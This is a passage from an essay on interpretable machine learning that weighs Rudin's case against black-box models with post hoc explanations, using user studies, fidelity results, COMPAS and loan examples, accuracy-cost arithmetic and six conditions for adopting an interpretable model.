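Sparse modeling methods limit the number of features, leaves or rules on the assumption that having fewer makes a model easier to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. The table shows how much each kind of added complexity increased the time people took to answer correctly.

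| Addition to the rules | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out and then use elsewhere in the rules. Each one added as much time as five or six extra lines, so a short set of rules with several new concepts can be slower to use than a longer set without any. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when each concept had a name and its own definition than when the conditions were written out within the rules.

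None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, which may explain why the added difficulty made them slower instead. The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one fact would change the outcome than to work out a recommendation, and their odds of being right were less than a quarter as high. This matters because a rejected applicant is likely to ask what would have to change, whereas tests of simulatability measure only whether people can work out what the model would predict.

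The apartment experiments also suggest that a model's size affects how well people can predict its output. When the coefficients were visible, people did better with a two-feature model than with an eight-feature one. But people who saw all eight coefficients did worse than people who saw none.

Counts are therefore a reasonable guide to which of two models is easier to read when both have the same form and clearly different sizes. They don't reliably show whether people will notice mistakes, or which model is easier to read when the two are of different kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares coefficient counts only among linear models and node counts only among trees.

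Counting features also treats them all as equally easy to understand. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, 2026) selects features partly by how well people understand them. One survey item asks people to imagine a loan decision justified by a particular feature and consider whether they would understand it.

The size of the whole model may hardly matter to the person affected by a decision. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) propose measuring sparsity separately for each decision. Their measure is the smallest number of an applicant's values that must be replaced with those of a reference case to change the outcome. If a model has 40 features but replacing just two values turns a rejection into an approval, the decision has a value of two.

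Rudin gives a related example of a bank that rejects anyone who matches at least one of several hundred rules. A rejected applicant needs to see only one matching rule to know why the bank said no. That rule fully justifies the rejection, but it may not be enough to plan a successful application. If the applicant matches three rules and fixes only one of those problems, the bank will still say no.

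### An explanation that agrees 90% of the time

In her third premise, Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't match a black box in every case. If it did, the explanation could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin concludes that a user can't fully trust such an explanation or the black box it describes.

An explanation that agrees with 90% of a black box's decisions can still be wrong about half of its rejections. Suppose a bank's black box rejects 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and the bank explains the decisions with a short rule list that matches 9,000 of them. If the disagreements are evenly split, the list would reject 500 people whom the black box approved and approve 500 whom it rejected. Those 500 rejected applicants would get no valid explanation, although rejected applicants are the ones who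 most need one. A rule that approves everyone would also match 90% of the decisions, and it would explain none of the rejections.

The bank can find the 1,000 disagreements by running both models on every application. Checking the explanation is harder when the models agree, because they can reach the same answer for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organization that fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses race could then match the scores closely without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

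An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that affect a network's prediction but doesn't show how the network uses them. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

Defenders of post hoc methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to describe the whole model to be true. "You would have got the loan if you had owed $1,000 less" is a claim about one applicant, and the bank can check it by running the black box on the altered application. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong somewhere applies to simplified copies of a model, not to a checked statement like this one.

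Rudin answers that there are usually several such statements, and the bank doesn't know which is the most useful. One applicant might find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and save more, while another might find it easier to get a job that pays $500 more a week. Readable models have the same problem, although an applicant with a scorecard can look for other routes to approval. Such statements may also be less clear than they seem. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan experiment in which people who saw them understood the explanation less well than people who saw which features had influenced the prediction.

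A second reply is that explanations keep most of the useful information. Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt predictors from explanations alone and tested them on the real outcomes:

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves come within 0.022 AUC of the black box, which supports the reply. But the additive model is slightly more accurate than the SHAP curves, with an AUC 0.017 below the black box's on these datasets, and it needs no black box. Anyone content to read a sum of curves can use the additive model directly, and its curves show exactly how it makes its predictions.

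Selbæk and Hammer also found that it can be hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. They deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether common quality measures detected the damage. The infidelity measure could fail to detect shuffled explanations, and measures that reward simple, sparse explanations rated the damaged versions better than the originals.

If the first premise holds, the third needs only the modest claim that post hoc explanations add a source of error and the black box offers no extra accuracy to make up for it. The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't establish that people make better decisions with an interpretable model than with a black box that comes with an explanation. Neither the apartment experiments nor the CALM study made that comparison.

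### The work of building a readable model

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take much more work. Experts in the field have to help decide what counts as readable and which features make sense, and the resulting optimization problems are harder to solve. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scorecard by hand before they used RiskSLIM. Many organizations have no analysts with the right training.

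Some of this work improves predictions enough to justify the effort. In the project on New York's manholes, corrections that came from reading the models helped much more than the choice of algorithm, which made a difference of at most 1%.

Computing time is a minor concern for most tables. On the laptop that ran the CALM experiments, XGBoost trained in half a second or less. The boosting machine took a median of 4 seconds and CALM 21 seconds, and CALM never needed more than about two minutes. Exact searches for trees can take much longer, and interpretable neural networks can require far more computation.

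Rudin sees commercial interests as the hardest obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction can't make much money from a rule list that anyone can copy. Short formulas are easier for outsiders to reconstruct, which gives companies a reason to make their models complicated. The company also doesn't suffer when a mistake in a score keeps someone in prison.

Some of these models are black boxes because they are secret rather than complex. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. In such cases, courts may need disclosure of the existing model more than a new algorithm.

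Companies sometimes argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower. This argument works for features like unpaid debt but is less convincing for fraud, because if a bank announces that it investigates transfers of $10,000 or more, fraudsters can send $9,999.

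Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Developers could receive a single payment for a model and release it to the public. The weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule would be easier to adopt, but it would give the seller a reason to train the interpretable model poorly. One inaccurate interpretable model doesn't prove that they are all inaccurate, so a regulator would need someone independent to search for a better one.

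### The price of half a point

A small difference in accuracy can still mean many extra mistakes. Suppose a bank makes a million decisions a year, and its black box is right 90.5% of the time while an interpretable model is right 90% of the time. The interpretable model would make 100,000 errors a year, 5,000 more than the black box. If each error costs $1,000, the extra errors cost $5 million a year.

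Rudin argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. Here, the comparison may favour the black box, because $5 million would pay for a large team to test and monitor it. In a clinic that makes 2,000 decisions a year, the same half a percentage point means only ten more errors, though one of them could be fatal.

People who review the interpretable model's decisions might correct enough errors to match the black box's accuracy. If they corrected 5% of its 100,000 errors, they would remove the extra 5,000. But if they also wrongly overturned 0.5% of its 900,000 correct decisions, they would add 4,500 errors, for a net reduction of only 500. The apartment experiments are discouraging, because people's own estimates for ordinary apartments were worse than the model's.

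Data-entry mistakes could also narrow the gap by making the black box less accurate. If staff get each of the roughly 130 answers COMPAS needs wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model that uses three facts. However, a mistake in one of three facts is more likely to change the result than a mistake in one of 130. If the test data contain the same kinds of mistakes, the measured accuracy already reflects them. The advantage also depends on using few features, so an interpretable additive model with 130 curves wouldn't have it.

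### When an interpretable model is a real alternative

An interpretable model that does well on a benchmark may still be unsuitable for a particular court, bank or hospital. To be a real alternative there, it should meet six conditions:

1. **The loss of accuracy is acceptable for this decision.** The organization should set a limit in advance, count the errors that matter most, and compare the model with the strongest black box available on recent local cases. Small tests aren't enough. If two models have equal scores but disagree on 4% of cases, a test on 1,000 cases leaves an uncertainty of about 1.2 points either way, and a test on 10,000 leaves 0.4. Only the larger test can rule out a loss of half a point. The results should also be acceptable for small groups, which sparse models can serve badly.
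2. **Its features make sense and are available in time.** The people using the model need to know what each feature means, and staff must be able to record it reliably before the decision.
3. **Its readers can do what they need to do with it.** A hospital could give doctors old cases that include some known errors, and see whether they catch more of them with the interpretable model than with a black box and an explanation. A count of leaves or features can't replace this test.
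4. **Someone can act on what they see.** Reviewers need time, authority and information that the model lacks, and the organization should keep records to see whether their changes improve the results. If a system approves card payments in milliseconds, nobody will review them one by one, and the benefit has to come from auditing the model beforehand.
5. **The right people can see all of it.** A secret scorecard is no more use to a defendant than a secret neural network.
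6. **The organization can maintain it.** Analysts need to be able to correct the model when they find a problem like the asthma effect, and then test it again, because removing one term can leave the same pattern in others.

How much each condition matters depends on the decision. A defendant's right to challenge a score may justify some loss of accuracy, provided the defence can use the model to find a mistake. The case for accepting that loss is weaker for an automatic fraud filter, since few people will ever read the reasons for a single decision.
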